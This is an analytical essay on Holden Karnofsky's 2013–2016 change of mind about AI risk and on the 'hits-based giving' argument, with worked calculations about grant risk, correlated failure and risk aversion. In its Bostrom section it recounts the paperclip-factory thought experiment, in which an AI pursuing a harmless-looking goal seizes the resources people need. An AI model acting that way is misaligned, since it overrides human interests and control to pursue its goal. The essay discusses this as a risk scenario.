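He began to doubt his explanation after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. This was second-hand, but it made it plausible that researchers were silent for reasons other than having a rebuttal.

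In January 2014 GiveWell Labs started a shallow investigation of AI risk and talked to a few AI researchers. That month Karnofsky also met MIRI's leaders, who were still unclear about his position (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). Yudkowsky said he had not seen Karnofsky go on record at any length about existential risk (a risk of ending humanity or permanently curtailing its potential). Karnofsky answered that the right focus was the wider class of global catastrophic risks. By June he was asking whether so few people worked on AI risk because others had good reason to think action unnecessary, or because they were neglecting something useful. He guessed that it was neglect, and hoped to make the cause a priority.

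Then, in 2014, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky said the book's publication and the general reaction to it led to his most dramatic change of mind. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

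Instead the book received much positive attention, some of it from public figures. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* illustrates the concern with an AI that manages a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. GiveWell's staff thought this story unlikely, but it shows how a system with a harmless-looking goal could seize resources that people need.

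Karnofsky also read the criticisms he came across, including some by AI researchers, and didn't find them compelling. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher making an argument like his own about tools and agents.

The book was a fair test of whether experts had an unwritten rebuttal. It presented an old argument to the people who were supposed to have the answer, and Karnofsky saw no good answer from them. But he had once felt unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments, and now he was judging the experts' criticisms of those arguments. A layman can often see that a written objection misses the point, which is easier than guessing at an unwritten one, but he may also underrate a technical objection he doesn't fully follow.

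He was less consistent about his own tool argument. He thought it less likely to be important because no researcher used it. But if researchers had barely thought about AI risk, their silence about the argument was as uninformative as their silence about MIRI had been. Their silence did count against his theory that the tool argument explained their lack of interest.

The last major event was a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Karnofsky had paused his investigation to wait for it. He acknowledged that the open letter published afterwards was too broad to clearly endorse *Superintelligence*. But from everything he knew, including reports from attendees, he concluded that his guess that strong hidden counterarguments existed had been "falsified". That word is too strong,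 because researchers who thought the subject silly had little reason to go to Puerto Rico. The conference could show that some serious people were worried, but not that the others had no rebuttal.

### What he learned about the technology

Karnofsky also learned more about machine learning. In deep learning, engineers train a large network of simple numerical units on examples. They can see every number in the network but can't easily work out why it gives a particular answer. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher.

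Deep learning and reinforcement learning both weakened Karnofsky's case for the tool approach. A tool is supposed to explain its recommendation to the user, and he had guessed that designers could generally make an algorithm transparent enough for that. Deep learning suggested they couldn't, and reinforcement learning suggested that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had previously considered both possibilities unlikely. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

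These reasons concern what people can build, so they don't depend on the praise for Bostrom's book. But Karnofsky partly inferred them from the excitement around the two methods, and they have proved only partly right. Large networks are still hard to explain, but chatbots that only answered questions came into wide use before agents did. During 2015 he also significantly changed his estimate of how soon AI might transform society, which made the cause more attractive to him.

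### A subject without experts

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that the value alignment problem was a real risk and that no existing field had the relevant expertise. The subject mixed technical and social questions, didn't bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem, and didn't naturally belong to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. He had previously counted MIRI's lack of expert support against it, but now he thought its staff were about as close to experts as anyone.

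This goes a little too far. A machine-learning researcher may know nothing about the long-term future and still know enough about how systems learn to refute one step of the argument. The mainstream also hadn't overlooked the problem entirely. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating it clearly in 1960. Wiener reached the worry decades before MIRI existed, which makes it more credible. Their article was part of an exchange with another AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, so AI experts were arguing about the risk in public within weeks of Karnofsky's announcement.

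Karnofsky still wasn't sure that AI risk was a good cause for a donor. If the events of 2014 and 2015 had convinced him, they might have convinced other funders too, in which case the cause would no longer be neglected. Elon Musk had already made a large gift to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy spent 2015 looking into the field and made a first grant, and in 2016 Karnofsky described AI risk as an outstanding opportunity.

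Karnofsky said he had always been willing to back a strange idea after investigating it thoroughly and unwilling to back one he hadn't investigated much, and that this part of his evidence standard hadn't changed. But he would now start such investigations more readily and give them more time. He would also require less proof before concluding that experts were ignoring an idea rather than rejecting it. Requiring less proof is the riskier change, because it makes the experts' lack of support easier to dismiss.

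### From odd company to peer group

The people who introduced Karnofsky to AI risk belonged to the circle around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, much of which later became part of effective altruism. He liked their blogs and their habit of arguing intensely and explicitly about why they believed things, and he spent some of his free time with them in New York. But he was suspicious of his affinity for them. He thought he and they might give too much weight to arguments phrased in a certain kind of language, and he wanted to become more like people who had achieved a lot.

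He had the same doubts about these acquaintances' achievements and self-confidence as about MIRI's, and he distrusted their short arguments for enormous conclusions. Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, for example, takes about five pages to conclude that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should simply minimise existential risk. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on friends, they generally thought the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". His contacts in the community suspected he was rejecting the ideas just because they sounded absurd. He admitted that this might have been a factor, perhaps a major one, but said he had watched for it.

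The biggest new observation was AI risk itself, which he now saw as a case where the community had been early and right to raise an issue. He had others:

- Open Philanthropy assessed causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability between 2013 and 2015. Most of those that excited the community did very well, including farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics.
- Key staff at MIRI and FHI expected to show that their main scenarios had a probability of at least 1%, or at least 10%, so they didn't need Pascal's mugging. The January 2014 conversation helped convince him of this.
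- Carl Shulman, one of his early contacts, turned out to read research about as critically as GiveWell did.
- MIRI was better run and had dealt with some of his complaints from 2012.

Anyone who worked with MIRI could check whether it was better run. AI risk is harder to count as a success for the community, because nobody yet knew whether the work would prove worthwhile, and Karnofsky said it was "far from a settled case". He also wrote that his growing respect for the community made him more willing to trust its arguments about AI. His belief in the cause and his opinion of the community therefore strengthened each other, and an error in either would have spread to the other. The agreement about causes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many GiveWell and Open Philanthropy employees identified as effective altruists.

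Karnofsky himself raised the question of social influence, and thought his changing social circle had been a relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a former FHI researcher who had joined Open Philanthropy and had much stronger ties to the community. Some of Karnofsky's exposure to the community's views came through Beckstead, who also led Open Philanthropy's new work on grants to help it grow. Karnofsky's other housemates tended to be sympathetic outsiders like himself, and he had little social contact with other members. People are poor judges of how much their friends influence them, so his assessment isn't very reassuring, but his readers knew of the connection and could allow for it.

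He now regarded the community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group", people who shared its goal of doing as much good as possible and could criticise its work from the inside. He also stopped trying to become more like conventionally successful people. He reasoned that if they were better guides, he should have moved towards their views as he learned more, but instead he had moved away from them. He decided that these people were often too busy to think carefully about such topics, or had trained their thinking for other work. That may well be true of a machine-learning researcher who has never considered the long-term risks, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss disagreement from almost any successful person, so it needs checking in each case.

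*Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (Karnofsky, 2017) describes a related change. In 2007 Karnofsky had accused large foundations of "mind-blowing arrogance" for keeping their reasoning confidential, because he believed that useful insight was widely spread among the public. After nearly a decade of publishing his own organisations' reasoning, he could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed a view. The valuable criticism came from a small number of well-informed people, most of whom had some relationship with the funder. He accepted as partly right the simpler explanation that he had wanted openness as an outsider and needed it less as an insider. A funder that depends on such critics saves a lot of time, but it is likely to miss mistakes it shares with them.

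### Are feedback loops necessary?

The third change was the hardest for Karnofsky to trace. In 2007 he believed a person reasoning alone was very unlikely to reach correct conclusions. He thought good ideas came from feedback loops, or from competition in which many people try things and others copy what visibly works. Charities seemed to have little of either, and he hoped GiveWell could supply some of the missing feedback by measuring results. Work on AI risk looked like an extreme case of the same problem.

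One of GiveWell Labs's earliest projects was to study the history of philanthropy, starting with a scan of 100 claimed successes. Karnofsky was surprised by how many there were and how impressive they looked. Many had involved little trial and error and had turned out close to the original plan. His 2016 essay on hits-based giving describes individual cases, such as the Green Revolution in farming. He had also learned from GiveWell's work that charities' results were much harder to measure than he had expected. By his old reasoning, this meant charities should be even less effective than he had feared, but on site visits he found fewer problems than he had expected.

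His wider reading of history supported the same conclusion. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had faced little competition or accountability and still produced great value by aiming explicitly at long-run results. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple principles to positions that many of his contemporaries found repugnant, such as equal rights for women and an end to laws against homosexual acts. Karnofsky expected this method to have also led Bentham to many terrible conclusions, but he came across no obvious ones. Many early scientists seemed to have been right on sparse evidence, some in more than one field. Karnofsky mentions Immanuel Kant's work on astronomy and Svante Arrhenius's on the greenhouse effect.

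The obvious worry is survivorship bias, which means judging a method only by the cases that worked. If 1,000 thinkers each make a bold claim and 1% are right by luck, those ten may become famous, and someone who reads only about them will think bold claims are usually right. Karnofsky knew this and gave three replies. Many of the philanthropic successes came from a very few large foundations, so they were unlikely to be the lucky few among an enormous number of funders. Some scientists had made several contributions in different fields. And when he looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subject, he found some, such as the chemist Linus Pauling on vitamin C, but fewer than he expected.

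The point about scientists is his best reply. If one person in 100 is right by luck, only one in 10,000 will be right twice by luck. The point about foundations is weaker, because a few foundations can still make thousands of grants, and a list of claimed successes leaves out the grants that failed. He also admitted that he hadn't kept good records of his reading.

Some of the examples also support less than he wanted them to. Bentham looks prescient because people today share many of his views, but they may do so partly because he argued for them so well. Bell Labs had few competitors, but experiments constantly showed its engineers whether their devices worked. It is therefore better evidence that research can succeed without competition than that reasoning can succeed without tests. People working on the risks of superintelligent machines in 2016 had no such machines to experiment on.

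But Karnofsky was correcting what he called a "fairly extreme" belief, that feedback loops were *necessary* for doing much good. A few clear counterexamples are enough to refute that belief, even if many failures went unrecorded. They don't show how often projects without feedback succeed, but Karnofsky concluded only that there was "a reasonable degree of hope" for such projects, especially when people used logical, empirical and scientific reasoning.

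### Could the same steps have led to a false idea?

Apart from the technical points and the new estimate of timing, Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk mostly because of who took it seriously, who didn't, and how well they argued. That is reasonable evidence for someone who can't settle the technical questions himself, and rationalists use it too. *Book Review* (2020), on the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, treats Russell's later book *Human Compatible* as important partly because a scientist of his standing wrote it.

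Such support counts for more when people reached their views independently. Bostrom's book added little, because he and Yudkowsky had been debating the subject on a mailing list since at least 1998. Russell's support carried more weight because he had made his reputation in mainstream AI. But someone can agree that a problem exists without thinking it is likely to cause a catastrophe, or that a donor can do much about it.

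Karnofsky's steps would probably also lead him to take seriously a mistaken idea about some future technology if no field studied it, a respected philosopher presented it well, a few prominent scientists agreed, and the critics replied hastily. The steps would protect him from an error that somebody already knew about, because the publicity would give that person a reason to speak up, but not from one that nobody could yet detect. When Pauling, a Nobel laureate, helped popularize large doses of vitamin C, doctors could at least test his claims in trials. In 2016 there was no comparable test for the claim that advanced AI might destroy humanity.

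A community's record of past predictions could provide a partial check. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best. Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team would be able to develop AGI before 2010. A group that makes many bold claims will be right early about something, so its best prediction is weak evidence of its reliability unless someone also counts the bad ones. When Garfinkel linked to his essay on LessWrong, one reader suggested that researchers who disagreed with Yudkowsky might not bother to engage with him or the communities around him. Karnofsky had given up a very similar explanation. The reception of *Superintelligence* makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

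Karnofsky therefore had good reason to stop treating experts' silence as a refutation of AI risk and to investigate the risk properly, but the same evidence was much less useful for judging how large the risk was.

### What he kept, and how readers responded

Karnofsky still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. In the longer Open Philanthropy document, he insisted on vetting ideas thoroughly before taking any serious action, and he thought only some effective altruists did this. He wrote that much of the community, including the people who had impressed him most, still gave feedback loops too little weight. For donors with very little time to think about how to do the most good, he considered it "highly defensible" to keep something like his old view and support GiveWell's top charities.

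He also still rejected the claim that such donors were irrational if they cared about future generations. In an edited email exchange published by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky reconstructed a typical conversation about this from around 2009. A LessWrong reader says he doesn't follow GiveWell's recommendations because he thinks future people have value. Karnofsky is puzzled, since he thinks so too, and the reader asks why he isn't recommending work on existential risk. Karnofsky had found many people unreasonable in how they compared AMF with MIRI.

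Karnofsky considered whether he should have changed his mind sooner, and whether stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people had held him back. It didn't feel that way to him. He had understood the basic arguments all along and had needed new observations to be convinced, though he acknowledged that others had educated themselves better with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him. He wrote that his current views might be at least as flawed as the old ones, and that he wouldn't necessarily call a reader unreasonable for keeping the old ones.

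The summary drew no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. MIRI, which was raising money that month, told donors that a recent grant from Open Philanthropy was "not a full endorsement" and that the two organisations disagreed about MIRI's research approach. This shows that Karnofsky had accepted the problem but not MIRI's solution. In early 2017 a reader, Vipul Naik, complained that Karnofsky's precise arguments were hard to make out, even where he had tried to be concrete, as in this post.

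Some rationalists thought Karnofsky had simply been slow. In 2022 Gwern Branwen, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, cited the 2016 document as evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. He said Karnofsky began by denying that there was any problem, retreated to the tool idea and eventually abandoned that too. This exaggerates how much Karnofsky's view changed, since he had taken the problem seriously in 2007 and still saw some potential in tools in 2016. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same document, that MIRI's way of presenting its case had deprived the cause of four years of support. Karnofsky's account partly supports both views. He credited the community with bringing attention to the risk, but his largest change came only after Bostrom had made much the same case more carefully.

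## What does the 2016 argument for hits-based giving say, and does it hold?

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) argues for funding projects that will probably fail. Open Philanthropy published it on 4 April 2016, five months before Karnofsky announced his change of mind about AI risk. He wrote that the funder would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes accounted for most of the good philanthropy does, as in a "hits business". In a 2017 talk, he called this a consistent theme of the funder's work (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

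His argument starts from two imaginary grants of $1 million.

- One grant will certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths: 1 × 500 = 500.
- The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and otherwise does nothing: 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 500.

Karnofsky considered these equally promising. He had no basic preference for safe or risky grants. He thought this was unusual, because most funders he had met strongly preferred one or the other.

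The example shows that a donor who wants to do the most good shouldn't turn a project down just because it will probably fail. But it doesn't favour risky projects, since the two grants tie, and they tie only because the donor knows the 10% and the 5,000 for certain. In practice both numbers are guesses, which Karnofsky's 2011 formula would mark down. Suppose a donor's prior is that $1 million prevents 100 deaths on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and that the estimate of 500 for the risky grant has an error of 500. Then its adjusted value is:

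(100/100² + 500/500²) ÷ (1/100² + 1/500²) ≈ 115

The certain grant has no error to adjust for, so it stays at 500. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder's current version of the essay, partly accepts this point. It keeps the two imaginary grants but adds that staff suspect their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to choose the safer option.

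Karnofsky therefore needed a reason to expect that risky projects would often have the higher expected value. He offered three: the history of philanthropy, the freedom philanthropists have, and the example of venture capital.

### Past hits

The essay on Open Philanthropy's site describes three past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries, which is widely seen as the start of the Green Revolution. Karnofsky cites Wikipedia for the claim that the Green Revolution saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, according to Jonathan Eig's book *The Birth of the Pill*. Steven Teles, in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, argues that conservative donors spent heavily on long-term goals without being able to predict success,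 and eventually changed how the legal profession works.

Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, regardless of whether they were good. Coefficient Giving has since replaced the example of the legal movement with the polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed with money from the nonprofit March of Dimes while many scientists were skeptical.

Karnofsky's examples may also suffer from survivorship bias, as he acknowledged in a footnote. He argued that he hadn't drawn them from a huge number of candidates, since even before their famous gifts these donors would probably all have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. But he also chose the issues with hindsight, so he may have passed over many others where the prominent donors achieved little.

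However, Karnofsky's argument works even if hits are rare, as long as they are big enough. Suppose the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only 1% of the billion lives. That is still 10 million lives, which would cost about $50 billion to save at GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per death averted by nets in Uganda. The billion is a rough figure, and other people might have bred similar crops a few years later, but even if the foundation's impact was much smaller than this, one such success would make up for many failures.

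Like Bell Labs, the historical cases are less helpful for AI because their results could be measured. Farmers could measure how much grain the new varieties produced, and doctors could test the pill and the vaccine on patients. These cases support funding a project before anyone can prove it will work, but they are much less informative about projects whose success might be undetectable even afterwards.

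### Freedom to fail, and the example of venture capital

Karnofsky's second reason was that philanthropists should do what other institutions can't. Philanthropists have less money than governments and investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify their spending to a wide audience. This lets them fund ideas that are new, may take decades to work, or would be recognised as important only by a specialist.

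This freedom makes both good and bad risks easier to take. A government that wastes money may lose an election, and an investor who chooses badly loses money, but a foundation can follow a poor strategy for as long as its endowment lasts.

Karnofsky referred readers to *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012) for the comparison with venture capital. Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, reported that the companies it had funded were worth about $10 billion in total, and that two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, accounted for about three quarters of this. Since a big winner could return 10,000 times the investment, Y Combinator could fund a thousand worthless companies for each winner and still end up with ten times its money. Graham also thought the best ideas usually look bad at first, because if they looked good somebody would already have tried them. For example, when he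 first heard about Facebook, he thought it was a site for students to waste time on.

Data from other funds support part of this argument. According to *High-risk, high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 20% of deals produce 90% of the returns in funds that return more than five times their money. In *Why startups are hard*, the investor Chen writes that these funds lose money on about the same share of deals as merely good funds, but do better because their winners are much bigger.

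But most of these investors fail far less often than Karnofsky was willing to. According to the forum post, 40% of venture deals lose money, not 90%. In Fortune's *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (2010), a venture investor advised keeping failures below a third of all deals, seeking a decent return from the middle third, and putting more money into the winners. He warned against making every deal in the hope of catching one big success. *Can we apply start-up investing principles to non-profits?* points out that hedge funds depend even less on hits and more on analysis beforehand.

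Alexander Berger has come to a similar view about grants. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had expected the best ones to be either very safe or very risky. He has since found that grants in between, for policy advocacy or scientific research, can be about as cost-effective as proven health charities. This weakens the case for favouring long shots in general, though some may still be excellent.

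Venture investors also eventually find out whether they were right, because they can see how much each company ends up being worth. Graham says it takes about two years to recognise a big winner. Until then, the one thing he can measure precisely is how many startups raise money from other investors. He considers this misleading, because if all of them did, Y Combinator would almost certainly be choosing too cautiously.

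Donors have no equivalent of a company's price. *Venture Capital and Philanthropy*, an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argues that nonprofits rarely have clear goals and that their executives face little pressure to change while they can raise enough to cover their costs. It adds that foundations lack an investor's control, so a charity can ignore their advice when it needs that advice most.

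Coefficient Giving now tries to fund only organisations with clear goals and visible outputs, and won't fund a project if staff can't say what success would look like. Staff also forecast the results of their grants and later check the forecasts. This is better than having no signal, but it works best for intermediate results. A research group may publish every paper it promised without reducing the risk from AI, just as a startup may raise plenty of money and never make a profit.

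Shareholders can lose only the money they invest, but a grant can also do harm. Suppose the risky grant in Karnofsky's example has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 5% chance of causing 5,000. Its expected value falls from 500 deaths prevented to 250, and if the chance of harm is 10%, it falls to zero. Karnofsky raised this worry about MIRI's work in 2012. The 2016 essay advises funders to consider the worst plausible case, and the current version says this case must be acceptable. The advice is sensible, but funders will find it as hard to foresee harms as to foresee hits.

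### The rules he set aside

Karnofsky listed seven principles that he thought were sound for many decisions but wrong for hits-based giving. He asked whether each would fit the best grants imaginable, such as the one that led to the Green Revolution, and dropped any principle that would systematically discourage the biggest hits.

This test counts the hits a rule would prevent but not the failures it would also prevent. Suppose a rule would reject 1,000 strange proposals that cost $1 million each, and only one would be a hit. Funding them all would cost $1 billion, which could prevent 500,000 deaths at the rate of Karnofsky's safe grant. Dropping the rule is worthwhile only if the hit does more good than that, or if the funder can tell in advance which proposals are hopeless. Graham's essay also warns that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad.

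**Strong evidence and a high probability of success.** Gathering good evidence takes a lot of time and money, so Karnofsky expected well-tested ideas to usually have other funders already. Some work, such as influencing policy, is also hard to test in a way that predicts the result. Without strong evidence, a funder can seldom justify assigning a grant a high probability of success. He is right that well-tested ideas tend to have other funders, but bed nets are an exception. They have been tested in many trials, and GiveWell still finds places that need more of them.

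Karnofsky wanted to know what experts and most other people thought, but he didn't think he had to agree with them. He argued that an idea they already supported was unlikely to be neglected, and that changing their minds might itself be a hit. He would take it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with him, but where experts disagreed, he thought a funder could often learn enough to choose a side. AI risk had some expert support by 2016, since Stuart Russell took it seriously. But that much support is easy to get, because almost any idea can attract an expert or two.

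**Avoiding controversy.** All three historical hits involved some controversy. Karnofsky thought governments and other funders had neglected research on the pill partly because it was so controversial, and that this neglect gave McCormick's money its large effect. He accepted that when two groups spend money opposing each other, both might do more good by helping people directly. He saw this as a reason to prefer GiveWell's charities, but thought a funder looking for hits had to set it aside.

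Karnofsky didn't want to require a full public justification for every grant, because he feared that staff would avoid good grants they expected to have trouble explaining. His example was Open Philanthropy's work on policies to stabilise the economy, which he thought other funders neglected partly because it was so hard to explain. Staff therefore recommended grants in internal documents, which colleagues later adapted for the public. Karnofsky still wanted readers to be able to learn the main arguments on both sides, the key premises, how Open Philanthropy had decided, and what they could do to reach a confident view themselves. But he said that these public documents, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give people who didn't already trust Open Philanthropy enough reason to accept its judgment.

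**Strict avoidance of bubbles and conflicts of interest.** If Karnofsky had asked his friends in the effective altruism community not to advise him or apply for grants, he would have lost some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He proposed five safeguards instead:

- tell decision-makers about any relevant connections
- look for opposing views and the best counterarguments
- have key staff understand the main issues themselves, where practical
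- ask how relationships might be distorting their judgment
- consult colleagues who have no such relationships

Karnofsky thought conflicts of interest would be a major problem for a funder seeking the best-supported projects, but was less clear about how much they would harm a hits-based funder. They seem more likely to be a major problem for the hits-based funder. A trial of bed nets has the same results whoever reads it, whereas the case for an unproven project depends heavily on someone's opinion of the people involved, which friendship can easily influence. A funder can also listen to a friend's idea and let someone else decide whether to fund it. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing personal relationships with the organisations it funded, so outsiders could no longer check for them on its grant pages.

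**Avoiding the look of overconfidence.** Karnofsky's ideal hit was an important idea whose potential the funder saw while most of the world did not. Outsiders would probably think the funder overconfident and badly informed, and he admitted that they might be right. This is realistic, but it means such a funder can learn little from criticism. If people will object to its best grants as well as its worst, it needs another way to tell them apart.

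### What he put in their place

Karnofsky admitted that it was hard to say what leads to hits. He offered seven working principles:

- Assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of the work.
- Consider the best and worst plausible cases, meaning how much good the project would do if it achieved all its goals and how much damage it could do if it was misguided.
- Understand the cause in depth, or build a trusting relationship with someone who does.
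- Have as few people as possible set strategy and make decisions.
- Support strong leaders with few or no conditions, instead of paying unremarkable people to carry out the funder's own plans.
- Know the other funders in the field, and hesitate to pay for things that suit them.
- Be wary of projects that fit conventional wisdom or serve a wealthy interest group, because someone else will probably fund them.

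Deep understanding is the most important of these because it helps with the problem that most ideas that look bad are bad. If a funder knows little about a field and finds an exciting project that nobody else supports, other funders may have had good reasons to refuse it. A specialist is more likely to know those reasons. Deep understanding doesn't fully solve the problem, since people who devote their careers to a cause usually believe in it already.

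Karnofsky wanted few decision-makers because compromises among many people tend to be defensible but rarely exceptional. He and Cari Tuna still had to approve every grant, but he hoped they could eventually leave most choices to the person who knew each cause best. In his ideal case, a trusted staff member is very excited about someone with an unusual approach. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky at first, but when he asks about its weaknesses, he finds that the staff member has already thought about them carefully. Karnofsky could catch carelessness this way, but he would be less likely to notice when a staff member had thought carefully and was still wrong.

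He also described three differences between a hits-based mentality and arrogance.

- An arrogant funder is certain that its favourite causes are the best and may dismiss other people's work. A hits-based funder can be excited about an idea and still be open about its doubts.
- An arrogant funder jumps to conclusions. A hits-based funder works hard to understand the arguments for and against its ideas, even if it can't answer every objection to everyone's satisfaction.
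- An arrogant funder may decide that the end justifies the means. A hits-based funder treats people with respect and avoids deception, coercion and other breaches of ordinary ethics.

Outsiders can observe at least some of this behaviour, which makes the list useful. The third difference also limits the harm a funder does when it is wrong. But a funder could be honest, careful and polite and still spend all its money on a mistaken idea, so the three differences can't show whether any of its grants are likely to be hits.

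### How many grants does it take?

If each of n grants has probability p of being a hit, and the grants are independent (one being a hit doesn't affect the others' chances), the probability of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

- 10 grants at 10% each: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%
- 50 grants at 10% each: 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%
- 50 grants at 1% each: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

A funder that makes 50 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, can therefore be almost sure of at least one hit. If each grant had a 1% chance, the funder would need about 300 grants to have a 95% chance of a hit. The same formula applies to harm. If each of 50 grants has a 1% chance of doing serious damage, the chance that at least one does is also about 39%.

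A funder can't easily tell whether its grants have a 10% or a 1% chance of success, even though this changes their expected value by a factor of ten. Suppose it initially thinks the two are equally likely. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about 35% if the true chance is 10%, and about 90% if it is 1%, so after ten failures the funder should be only about 72% confident that the true chance is 1%. After 50 failures it should be about 99% confident, but by then it has paid for 50 grants, and it can draw this conclusion only if it would have recognised a hit.

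### Why AI grants can fail together

AI grants aren't independent in this way, because nearly all of them depend on the same two assumptions, that advanced AI poses a serious risk and that people can do something now to reduce it. If either is false, those grants fail together, however good the researchers are.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that both assumptions are true. If they are, each grant has a 20% chance of success, and if not, it has none. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, as before, but the chance of at least one hit changes:

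- 10 grants: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%, instead of 65%
- 50 grants: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵⁰) ≈ 50%, instead of 99.5%

The funder can get closer to 50% by making more grants, but can never exceed it. Having few decision-makers can make this worse, because one person's mistaken view of which research is promising may affect every grant in the field.

Fifty grants, each with a 10% chance of being a hit, produce five hits on average whether or not they share an assumption. If every hit adds the same amount of good, sharing an assumption doesn't change the total expected value, so an expected-value maximiser would be indifferent to it.

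But hits against the same danger may not add up like this. Dropbox and Airbnb can both make money for an investor, whereas two projects can't each prevent the same extinction. In the extreme case, any one hit prevents the disaster and further hits add nothing, so the expected value depends only on the chance of at least one hit. The shared assumptions then cut the value of the 50 grants by about half, even though each grant on its own looks as good as before.

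Shared assumptions can also raise the chance of success. Perhaps preventing the disaster takes both a technical solution and a law that makes companies use it, and a separate grant funds each. If the two grants are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they share the assumptions, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%. So a funder can't find the total value of a set of AI grants by judging each one separately, because it depends on how the projects fit together.

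Open Philanthropy reduced the risk of all its grants failing together by also working on other causes, such as farm animal welfare, whose success doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. The AI grants could still fail together because they share assumptions. The hits-based argument can justify tolerating many failures among them, but the probability that those assumptions are true has to come from evidence about AI itself.

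### May a donor be risk-averse?

A donor could accept all these numbers, make no mistake in arithmetic, and still prefer to save 500 people for certain. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which people may give a good outcome less weight than its probability would suggest. One simple version squares the probability, so the 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths counts as 0.1² × 5,000 = 50 deaths prevented, compared with 500 for the safe grant.

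What the donor wants to avoid matters a great deal. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would leave it worth 0, and is otherwise worth 100. One grant adds 1 unit of good whatever happens, and another reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Both grants have an expected value of 1.

- If the donor is afraid of the world turning out badly, she applies the squared weights to the state of the world. The second grant raises its value from 0.9² × 100 = 81 to 0.91² × 100 = 82.81, a gain of 1.81. The first still adds 1, so she prefers the second.
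- If she is afraid of making no difference herself, she applies the weights to her own effect. The second grant has a 1% chance of saving 100 units, which is now worth 0.01² × 100 = 0.01. The first is again worth 1, so she prefers it by a wide margin.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that the fear of making no difference conflicts with benevolence, which the paper takes to be a wish for the world to be better. In one of its examples, the outcome depends on a coin toss. If the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and, say, 21 on tails, for a total of 10 or 21. B is better for the world, because both options give a half chance of 10, but B gives a half chance of 21 where A gives a half chance of 20. A donor who badly wants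 to be sure of making a difference will still choose A.

Such donors can also do worse as a group. In another example, two people each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. One risky project succeeds exactly when the other fails, so the two people save four lives in total whether both play it safe or both take the risk, but only the safe projects do harm. This is a good reason for donors to think about what they achieve together, though AI grants that share an assumption are more likely to fail at the same time than to offset each other's failures.

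Greaves and her colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference oneself is always wrong. But if a donor wants to help other people, it is hard to see why those people should get less help so that she can be more confident that she helped.

The choice has large practical effects. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* models donations to several causes, including two types of project to reduce existential risk. If the benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years, both types have at least five times the expected value of the next-best option. But with even a slight aversion to making no difference, or to doing harm, the riskier type ranks below doing nothing.

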